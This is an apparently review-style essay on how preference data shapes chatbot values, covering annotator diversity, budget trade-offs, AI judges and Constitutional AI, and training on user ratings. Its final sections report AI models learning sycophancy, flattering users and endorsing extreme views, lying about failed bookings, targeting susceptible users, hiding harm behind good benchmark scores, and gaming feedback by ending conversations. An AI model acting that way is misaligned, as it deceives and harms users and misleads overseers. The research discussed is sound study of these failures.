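Getting the same variety by sampling more answers would be expensive. If every prompt and model were alike, a rate of 15% for sets of four would mean that about 4% of single answers were traditional. To have a 60% chance of including at least one, a developer would need

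ln(0.4)/ln(0.96) ≈ 22

answers per prompt, and annotators would have to read them all. In reality some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer, so the number would be higher still.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more varied answers change what a model learns. They took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: PRISM's originals from 21 models, ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, and answers Llama 3.3 wrote when told to be diverse. An AI judge picked the answers that best fitted one value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. Models trained on either of the first two sets expressed the chosen value little more often than the models they started from, winning close to half of the comparisons. Models trained on the diverse set won around 70–90%.

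The same AI judge also scored the results, and its accuracy on a hand-labelled test was 86% for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Real annotators would be less single-minded, yet even this judge, which always tried to favour traditional values, could hardly move the model towards them by choosing between ordinary answers.

Diverse answers need no extra annotators, so a tight budget is unlikely to be the only reason preference datasets miss values. Developers may not have noticed the problem, or they may want their models to give secular advice by default. They may also have a technical reason. Lambert recommends comparing answers typical of the model being trained, but answers written to order are often ones the model would rarely give on its own. Gölz and colleagues' example of RLHF going badly wrong also relies on comparisons full of rare answers. It is not known whether diverse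 candidate answers cause that problem in practice.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately diverse answers and one ordinary Llama answer. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. A data vendor paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took two minutes, wages alone would have been between $218,000 and $700,000.

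### Asking a wider range of people

PRISM made more effort than most to recruit a varied annotator pool. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, although all were English-speaking online workers. The median participant made 19 comparisons. Anthropic's 2022 dataset has about six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but from only 115 annotators.

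The training test suggests that PRISM's comparisons captured less of this variety than they could have. If a judge that always favours traditional values can barely influence a model by choosing among PRISM's answers, recruiting more traditional participants would probably not have helped much. A developer who pays for a diverse annotator pool but shows everyone similar answers may waste much of that money.

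PRISM's participants also wrote two to five sentences about how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of replies, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted the model to give unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about how human a model should seem and whether it should have guardrails.

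Many replies distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. In the condolence example, someone might want a secular message by default and a religious one for a user who mentions their faith. A single choice between two answers can't express that rule, but choices on several versions of the prompt could, only if the developer thought to include one in which the user mentions their faith.

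The percentages show what people thought to mention, which isn't the same as what they care about. Replies averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention kindness may have taken it for granted. Sorting the replies was also subjective, and two people who did it independently agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.49). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that current methods must fail to identify what people want, because models still make things up even though users demand accuracy. A simpler explanation is that developers know users want accuracy but find it hard to deliver.

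Ali and colleagues trained separate models on the ratings of different groups to see whether the annotator pool affects a trained model. Everyone had rated answers from the same collection, and each group in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings, so the amount of data couldn't explain the results. GPT-4o-mini again scored the trained models.

| Groups compared | How the groups' ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
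|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | Women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | Liberals' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | White participants' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher |

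In the last two rows, the groups that saw more emotional awareness produced models with less of it. One possible explanation is that generous ratings change a model less. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal and white participants. The differences show that the annotator pool can affect a model, but not which group's model is kinder, because that depends on who judges kindness.

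The effects were also fairly small and narrow. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, made no significant difference to emotional awareness. The gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings was 0.035, slightly less than the 0.044 between those trained on five-level and two-level ratings. People within each group also disagreed a great deal (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44), so a developer who hired one conservative to represent all conservatives would learn mostly about that person's views.

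In this experiment, both sides of each comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so neither was a cheaper source of data. Cost affects which values get encoded when the cheapest available annotator pool leaves some people out. PRISM, for example, included people from 75 countries, but only those who could take part in English. Community Alignment included speakers of several other languages, and 66% of its comparisons are not in English, but Zhang and colleagues had to run the project in five countries.

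### More items or more annotators per item

Even in a varied annotator pool, disagreement can stay hidden if only one person judges each item, but paying more people per item leaves money for fewer items. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about this trade-off, largely because they have different goals.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, argue for one annotator per item. Their goal is to find out which of two finished classifiers is more accurate, where a classifier is a program that sorts items into two categories, such as safe and unsafe. Suppose that annotators are right 70% of the time. The majority of three annotators is then right 78.4% of the time. What matters for the comparison is how far a label beats a coin flip, which is 2 × 0.7 - 1 = 0.4 for one annotator and 2 × 0.784 - 1 = 0.568 for three. Three annotators therefore make each item more informative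 by a factor of

0.568/0.4 = 1.42

For the same money, the developer could label three times as many items, which improves the comparison by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73. Using three annotators per item improves it by a factor of at most 1.5, so labeling more items is always better under this approximation. Dorner and Hardt prove the result for any number of annotators and a large enough budget, and a search of nearly five billion smaller cases found no exception.

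The result can fail when new items are expensive. If an expert needs an hour to write a realistic medical prompt, asking three people to judge it may be better than paying for two more prompts. The result also assumes that every item has a correct label, which Dorner and Hardt define as the one most annotators would choose. In the condolence example, the 40% who prefer the religious answer would count as mistaken.

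Using one annotator per item can also be best when minority views should count. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves this for evaluations that estimate how well a classifier's labels suit individual people. A program that always picks the secular condolence agrees with 60% of people. Scoring it against the majority vote of three random annotators would make it seem right 64.8% of the time, and with a very large panel it would seem right every time. Scoring it against single labels gives the correct figure of 60% on average.

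Researchers need more annotators to test whether a model reflects how opinion divides on each item. If one model predicts a 60/40 split and another predicts 90/10, both name the same majority answer, so they get the same accuracy score. To tell them apart, researchers have to estimate the split. The standard error of an estimated 60% share is about 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with 100.

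*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to test how best to divide a fixed budget between more items and more annotators per item. The simulations were based on five datasets of human judgements, including ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They compared two simulated models, one whose answers had the same spread as people's and one with added errors, to see which combination of items and annotators most reliably identified the better model. For every dataset, at least one measure could identify it reliably with 1,000 judgements or fewer, but this almost always took more than ten annotators per item. Measures that compare the full spread of opinion benefited most from additional annotators.

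Those simulations treated every judgement as if it came from a new person. But an annotator who is strict about one conversation is probably strict about the next, and adding conversations doesn't cancel out that strictness. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

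When the simulation kept track of individual annotators, the best number of annotators per conversation rose from 40 to 100, given a budget of 1,000 judgements and a measure of the full spread of opinion. This would mean showing ten conversations to 100 people each instead of 25 conversations to 40 people each. The best number could be higher, because 100 was the largest tested. For accuracy, which considers only the most common label, the best number stayed at 40, and the test needed 5,000 judgements. On a separate dataset of toxic comments, one annotator per comment was best for accuracy, as Dorner and Hardt would expect.

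Ten conversations are far too few to check a chatbot's values across many subjects. In the simulation, the worse model had random errors in 30% of its responses, so they could appear on any subject. A real model might handle ten conversations about health and politics well and still respond badly to people who are grieving. Using 100 annotators per item is therefore a poor way to find out which questions matter, though it works well for measuring disagreement about a few important ones.

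These results are about evaluating finished models, and the best way to spend a training budget may be different. A reward model can learn from many similar prompts. If 1,000 people each judge a different message about grief, and 400 of them prefer the religious reply, the reward model can still learn the 60/40 split, as long as every message comes with both kinds of reply. But the developer can't tell whether people disagreed or whether a religious reply suited some messages better than others.

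Ali and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about training. About three people had rated each answer for toxicity, and the researchers combined these ratings in five ways.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First person's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only answers with identical ratings | 0.039 |

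The last version had much less data, because people gave differing ratings to 85% of the answers. Comparing average ratings with the first person's rating is fairer, since both leave one label per answer, and averaging worked considerably better. A developer who hired only the first person would have paid about a third as much and achieved 60% of the reduction in toxicity that all the ratings gave. For the full price, that developer could have bought single ratings of about three times as many answers, which the researchers didn't test. Dorner and Hardt cite earlier evidence that when people fine-tune language models, single labels on more examples tend to work better than repeated labels on fewer. The lower toxicity shows that ratings from several people contained useful information that a single rating missed, but it doesn't show that the model reflects minority views.

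A developer could save money by using extra annotators only where people are likely to disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis that found disagreement on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, with fewer than a quarter of those cases due purely to mistakes. If 300 of 1,000 prompts were contentious, assigning ten annotators to each of those and one to each of the others would produce 3,700 judgements and cost about $2,500 at the 2023 list price. Assigning ten annotators to every prompt would cost $6,700.

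Contentious prompts are hard to find in advance. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict from the text alone how much people would disagree about offensive, hateful or toxic language. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was about 0.3 to 0.45. The models did worst on items where people held opposite views, and often underestimated how divided people were. A developer who relied on them could therefore miss the prompts that most need extra annotators.

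Another option is to ask a few people first and hire more when they disagree. On a question that divides people 60/40, two random annotators disagree 48% of the time, so this check would miss more than half of such prompts. Starting with three would catch 72% of them, but would add two judgements to every prompt on which everyone agrees.

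## What happens when AI judges replace paid annotators

In 2023, a developer could buy about eleven AI judgements for the price of one human judgement. A developer who can't afford ten annotators per prompt may therefore be tempted to stop asking people altogether. But somebody still has to write the standard that an AI judge applies, and the judge has to interpret it.

### From a written principle to a reward

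The method originated at Anthropic, where researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages of training, each with its own set of 16 principles. The researchers called these principles a constitution.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers told the model to criticise its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and then to rewrite the answer. They did this four times per prompt and fine-tuned another model on the rewritten answers.

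In the second stage, an AI judge replaced the annotators. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the judge chose A or B according to a single principle, such as which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability the judge gave to each letter, so a label could be 70/30 rather than simply A. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which would have cost about $122,000 at the 2023 list price for human judgements. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

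A 70/30 label from an AI judge reflects one judge's uncertainty rather than the votes of ten annotators. When the researchers had the judge reason step by step first, it gave nearly every choice a probability close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so a near-certain verdict became a 60/40 split, with a score gap of 0.41. Among human annotators, that split would mean that four in ten disagreed with the majority, but here it came from a limit the researchers chose because it worked better.

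A developer can also leave out the reward model. In a variant tested by Lee and colleagues, the judge grades each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average grade, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to grade 8, 0.3 to grade 6 and 0.2 to grade 5, the result is

0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.8

which the researchers then rescale to lie between -1 and 1. This avoids the problem that a reward model goes out of date as the model in training changes.

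### Was the aim to save money?

Bai and colleagues give four motives for Constitutional AI. They wanted to test whether AI systems can help supervise other AI systems, to stop their assistant from dodging sensitive questions, to make its principles visible, and to avoid collecting new labels whenever they changed the objective. Avoiding new labels saves time and presumably money, and they also say AI supervision may be "more efficient" than human feedback. But they never mention the price of labels, and they kept paying people to judge helpfulness.

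Later projects are more direct about cost. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, say that a lack of money, time and knowledge keeps human datasets small, and they list lower cost among the advantages of AI feedback. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which reuses their prompts, also cites lower annotation costs as a reason for using an AI judge.

### A constitution is cheap to change

To change a value in a dataset of human judgements, a developer has to rewrite the instructions and buy new comparisons. With a constitution, the developer only has to edit a sentence and run the judge again. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated replies after their models became preachy and started adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers. The models' behaviour seemed to improve, although the researchers didn't measure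 by how much.

When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used to rewrite answers, the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers barely changed.

Anthropic published a very different constitution in January 2026. According to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it runs to more than 35,000 tokens and mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed standalone principles. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. The company says it changed the format because a model that understands the reasons will cope better with unfamiliar situations, and it doesn't mention annotation costs.

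A small group of people writes the principles that AI judges apply. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors and three other people, followed by "several Claude models, and many other contributors". Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback. Bai and colleagues (2022) admitted that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them.

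Human annotation didn't necessarily involve many more people than writing a constitution for an AI judge does. About 20 workers supplied most of the data for Anthropic's 2022 assistant, and they mostly applied their own ideas of a good answer. Outsiders can at least read a published constitution and object to it.

Outsiders can't read how an AI judge interprets the written principles. Suppose Anthropic added the sentence "Respect users' religious beliefs". A judge comparing two condolence messages would still have to decide whether a secular message is disrespectful to someone who has mentioned a church funeral, and whether a prayer would be presumptuous. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model learned a language model's interpretations of the principles. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to the new document.

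### Four grades for every answer

UltraFeedback shows how much can depend on a short list of criteria, since many open models later used the dataset. GPT-4 graded nearly 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty meant knowing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty. Cui and colleagues averaged the four grades to train a reward model.

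Consider how two condolences might do under this scheme. The religious one tells a believer that her father is with God. These grades are invented, but they follow the definitions:

| Aspect | Secular condolence | Religious condolence |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 5 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 3 |
| Honesty | 5 | 4 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 4.75 | 4.25 |

The judge gives the religious message a higher grade for helpfulness, but the message loses because it states something unproven with confidence. None of the grades measures whether an answer fits the user's beliefs.

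The same four aspects also guided the choice of prompts and the instructions given to the 17 models that wrote the answers, so values outside the list were neither graded nor deliberately varied. Cui and colleagues left out conversations about safety on purpose, and warned that models trained on the data might still behave unethically when provoked.

Cost explains why they used GPT-4, but it does little to explain which aspects they had it grade, since adding a fifth would have cost little more. They split the overall judgement into aspects to make grading less ambiguous, and this may have worked. A reward model trained partly on the separate grades predicted human choices slightly better than one trained partly on a single overall grade (71.0% against 69.9%, averaged over four datasets).

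Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another, and with their majority verdict 68.6% of the time. A judge that follows the majority is useful for predicting what most people like, but the result is little evidence of whether it can represent people who disagree with them.

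### Early results on quality

Lee and colleagues trained one model on human feedback and another on AI feedback, then had people judge the answers. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | 63% | 64% |
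| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The third is larger, but the human labels there were easier to outperform than careful ones would be. They came from Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data, in which, according to Chehbouni and colleagues' audit, only about 12% of the preferred answers were acceptable.

Constitutional AI reported that annotators judged its model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But the researchers had told these annotators to prefer answers that engage with the question, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasive ones. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which the researchers could also have given to human labelers.

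Training with an AI judge can also make people prefer a model's answers more often while making those answers worse. At Tencent, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge. People preferred the trained model's answers more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 of the 240 test prompts. The judge had rewarded detail and style over correctness. It agreed with people on 78% of pairs for open questions but only 48% for multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. Having the judge first check final answers against known solutions raised agreement on multiple-choice questions to 82% and cost only about 9% more per prompt, but this check can't be used for questions without known solutions, such as those about grief.

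### Whose judgements an AI judge reproduces

High overall agreement with people can hide serious errors. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give the example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the correct overall split of 50/50.

Researchers who checked for errors of this kind have reached different conclusions. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three models label online comments for toxicity or offensiveness and work emails for politeness. They collected about 75,000 AI labels, using four datasets and three versions of each prompt. They then calculated how likely a model was to agree with annotators of different genders, races and levels of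 education. The probabilities were all between 0.46 and 0.55, and the group that models agreed with more varied by dataset. For example, models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The amount of disagreement among people about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than anyone's background did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

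Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, disagree. They tested 23 open models on three tasks, two of which used the same comments and emails as Brown and colleagues. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the spread of ratings within each group, rather than checking single labels. Every post-trained model came closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step.

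The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. On the data they share, both found AI labels somewhat closer to white annotators' views, but neither found a large gap. Brown and colleagues put all non-white annotators in one group, which could hide a difference that affects only some of them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgements, similarly found that strong demographic differences were rare on single questions but detectable across many questions together. Even a slight lean can matter in training, because reinforcement learning may amplify it.

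Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling the judge whose view to take, an obvious remedy, often made it less accurate. When told to answer as a Black annotator, models with post-training predicted Black annotators' ratings less accurately than with no instruction. The table compares how far each group's actual ratings differed from the average with how far the instruction moved the models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

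| Group and task | Real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White annotators, offensiveness | -0.018 | -0.026 |
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | -0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else, but the models behaved as if women were more easily offended. Without post-training, the same models improved for every group when told to take that group's view, which suggests that post-training causes the problem. Bigger models were no better at taking another group's view.

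Training on data from the groups themselves may work better. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), a study of Singapore, open models' predictions about Indian residents aged 35 to 44 were 41% accurate before fine-tuning and 61% accurate after. But collecting the training data still requires asking enough people what they value.

All of this evidence is limited because rating how rude a comment is differs from choosing between two chatbot answers, and most of the models studied were small or are now old.

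### How many people 32 judges replace

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested whether a developer could recover the range of human opinion by asking many different AI models. They used questions about whether one sentence follows from another or best explains it. People often disagree about such questions, and each one had 100 human labels. They measured how far the split among 32 AI judges was from the split among people, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the human split equally closely.

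The condolence example shows how the calculation works. If people split 60/40, the expected squared error from asking one random person is

1 - (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48

and asking m people divides this by m. If all 32 judges choose the secular answer, their split is 100/0 and the squared error is

(1 - 0.6)² + (0 - 0.4)² = 0.32

The whole panel is then worth 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 people.

In the experiment, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three sets of questions. On a separate set of comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.5 people. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than four people on any of the three sets of questions.

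Choosing AI judges for their differences works better than choosing the most accurate ones. Researchers started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two in each with weaker models that made different mistakes. The new panels were more accurate as a group and came closer to matching how human annotators split.

These numbers are less bad than they look, because many human preference datasets have only one annotator per item, and the panel estimates how people are split on a single prompt better than one annotator does. But adding many similar prompts reduces the random error from single annotators, and it may never remove an error that all the models share.

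### Sending only some comparisons to people

Mixed designs keep the AI judge for most comparisons and pay people for the rest. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues developed a way to learn which comparisons should go to people and which to an AI judge, so that a model can train on both. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with AI labels for everything, trains a reward model on them, and uses the reward model's scores to find the hard-to-label items, which are the only ones people work on. Liu and colleagues similarly looked for pairs resembling those that their reward model had got wrong. But when Lee and colleagues combined human and AI feedback, they saw no improvement over human feedback alone.

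Most such methods ask which labels would improve the data as a whole. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, also ask whose preferences the AI judge gets wrong. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, first has a model predict each person's choice in every comparison. A person's score, U, is 1 minus the average squared error of these predictions, and buying a person's real answer removes the error for that comparison. The method spends a fixed number of human labels to maximise

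sum over people of w × (U + 0.5)^r / r

A developer can use the weight w to prioritise a chosen group. The setting r determines how much the worst-served people count. At r = 1, only the weighted average matters, and lowering r favours people with low scores.

The real answers are unknown before anyone buys them, so three other AI models estimate where the first model is wrong. If the first model gives a probability p that someone prefers the secular condolence, and the other three give q on average, the expected error is

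q × (1 - p)² + (1 - q) × p²

Suppose the first model gives a 90% chance that a woman prefers the secular message, but the other models average 40%. The expected error is 0.49. For a man to whom all the models give a 50% chance, it is 0.25. This method selects the woman to be asked, whereas one based on uncertainty would select the man, because the first model may be confidently wrong about her.

At each step, the method buys the label with the largest estimated gain, which is roughly the expected error times w times (U + 0.5)^(r - 1). With r = -5, someone with a score of U = 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as someone with a score of 0.90. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure chooses the best possible set of labels, given the models' estimates.

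They also prove that maximising average quality can fail a group whose needs the budget could have met. Suppose ten mourners and ten people with questions about formatting each have one comparison, and the developer can afford ten labels. The AI predictions give the mourners a score of 0.5 and the others 0.4. The mourners need a score of 1, while 0.4 is enough for the others.

| Who gets the ten labels | Mourners' score | Others' score | Average |
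|---|---|---|---|
| People with formatting questions | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Mourners | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

The first choice has the higher average, but only the second meets everyone's needs. The method would choose the second if it counted each mourner more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others. Ding and colleagues show that suitable weights exist whenever the budget can meet every group's needs, but the developer still has to know what those needs are.

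In the main test, a model was trained on purchased labels for 20% of the comparisons and the AI's predictions for the rest. This achieved 75-86% of the improvement in predicting people's choices that came from replacing all the AI labels with correct ones. Choosing comparisons by the first model's uncertainty, with the same priorities among people, achieved only 40-49%.

The training tests used synthetic preferences, so a "human label" was the dataset's recorded choice for an invented person. The total improvement was also small, probably one or two percentage points. Thirteen real people ranked some of the models' answers and placed the method's answers about as high as those of a model trained entirely on correct labels. But they judged what would suit the invented people, not what they wanted themselves.

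Giving some people priority over others affected the labelled data much more than the trained models. In the labelled data, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people gave them more than a third of the labels and raised their score by 9 to 10 points, at the expense of others. In the models trained on two of the datasets, changing the priorities moved each score by at most 0.13 points, although better-chosen labels did improve the models.

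### Could the savings pay for neglected groups?

The best argument for AI judges is that they free money for the questions where people's answers matter most. At 2023 list prices, 100,000 human judgements cost $67,000. AI labels for all of them, plus human labels for a fifth, would cost $19,400. The $47,600 saved could buy ten human judgements on each of about 7,100 contested prompts, or help to recruit people whom a cheap annotator pool leaves out. Human annotation is also a weak standard if it means one hurried contractor judging each comparison.

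But developers don't have to spend the savings this way. GPT-4 produced all of UltraFeedback's labels, and the dataset passed that one judge's preferences on to many models, whereas separate teams of annotators would at least have had different blind spots.

The harder problem is finding out which groups the AI judge neglects. Ding and colleagues' method uses other AI models to detect its mistakes. If they all assign a 90% probability to a religious woman wanting a secular condolence, her expected error is only 0.09, and her case gets low priority. This could easily happen, since 21 leading models all leaned towards secular values in Zhang and colleagues' English-language tests. In one of Ding and colleagues' datasets, the other models missed many of the errors, and the method achieved just over half of the gain in label quality that was possible with every correct answer known in advance.

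A developer could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of comparisons to people, including ones on which every model agrees. Those people would have to include religious mourners, and Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using a prompt instead of recruiting them.

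## What free ratings from users teach deployed chatbots

A company with a popular chatbot already has religious mourners among its users and can collect their opinions without recruiting or paying anyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the reasons developers are increasingly interested in training on users' ratings. Another is commercial, since people use a chatbot more when they like its answers.

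### What a click records

A thumbs-up costs a developer almost nothing, because the user supplies the judgement and the developer has already paid to produce the answer. But few answers get a rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot could attach to its answers. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. At that rate, the 100,000 hearts in their training data took about 100 million messages to collect. A company with few users may find paying annotators more realistic.

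These ratings also contain less information than a paid comparison. The user usually sees a single answer, so there is no second answer to compare it with. Rating is optional, but Han and colleagues treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, so a condolence that comforted someone who didn't click counted the same as one that offended. Users also tend to click as they read, before they have checked a fact or acted on advice. Han and colleagues' reward model, trained on hearts, was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

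### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

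One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 - w, the totals are

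frank: 8 - 3w  
flattering: 6 + 3w

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds one third. Below that point, adding users' ratings doesn't change which answer wins, so a developer could easily miss the danger. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI judged that users' ratings were "likely amplifying" the shift, but it gave no estimate of their share and no results from a model trained without them.

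Memory may contribute to inappropriate agreement even without new ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Several expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, among other things, so the company was partly testing the update with the same kind of signal it had used for training.

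By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings. OpenAI says it uses them because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Neither account gives cost as a reason.

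### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues had already tested how far a model might go to please its users. They had a safety-trained version of Llama 3 talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated the conversations. They then updated the model with KTO, a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, and repeated the cycle.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
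|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking with a faulty tool | Avoiding any mention of the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

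In most of these tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers also ran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

Such a small group matters because a model can get more approval by treating its members differently. If two users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of a warning, a model that warns everyone gets 98 approvals, while one that tells the two groups apart can get all 100. In the experiment, the model could tell them apart using users' background descriptions, even in versions that didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

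The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was to mix in safety data, including Anthropic's 2022 dataset, until it made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

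The experiment shows what training can do if some people give ratings like these, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their advice setting was unrealistic. They also point out that paid annotators are usually less exposed to targeting, because the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Anthropic's 2022 annotators were an exception, since they held the conversations themselves.

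### What real users rewarded

Han and colleagues ran the closest test with real people. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
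|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages. People often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn.

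Its tone also became more cheerful, while the length of its answers hardly changed. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, so a grieving user who wanted to talk might get a warm goodbye instead. In one example, a user was having a bad day, and the reward model gave a higher score to a reply that ended with a list of resources than to one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind.

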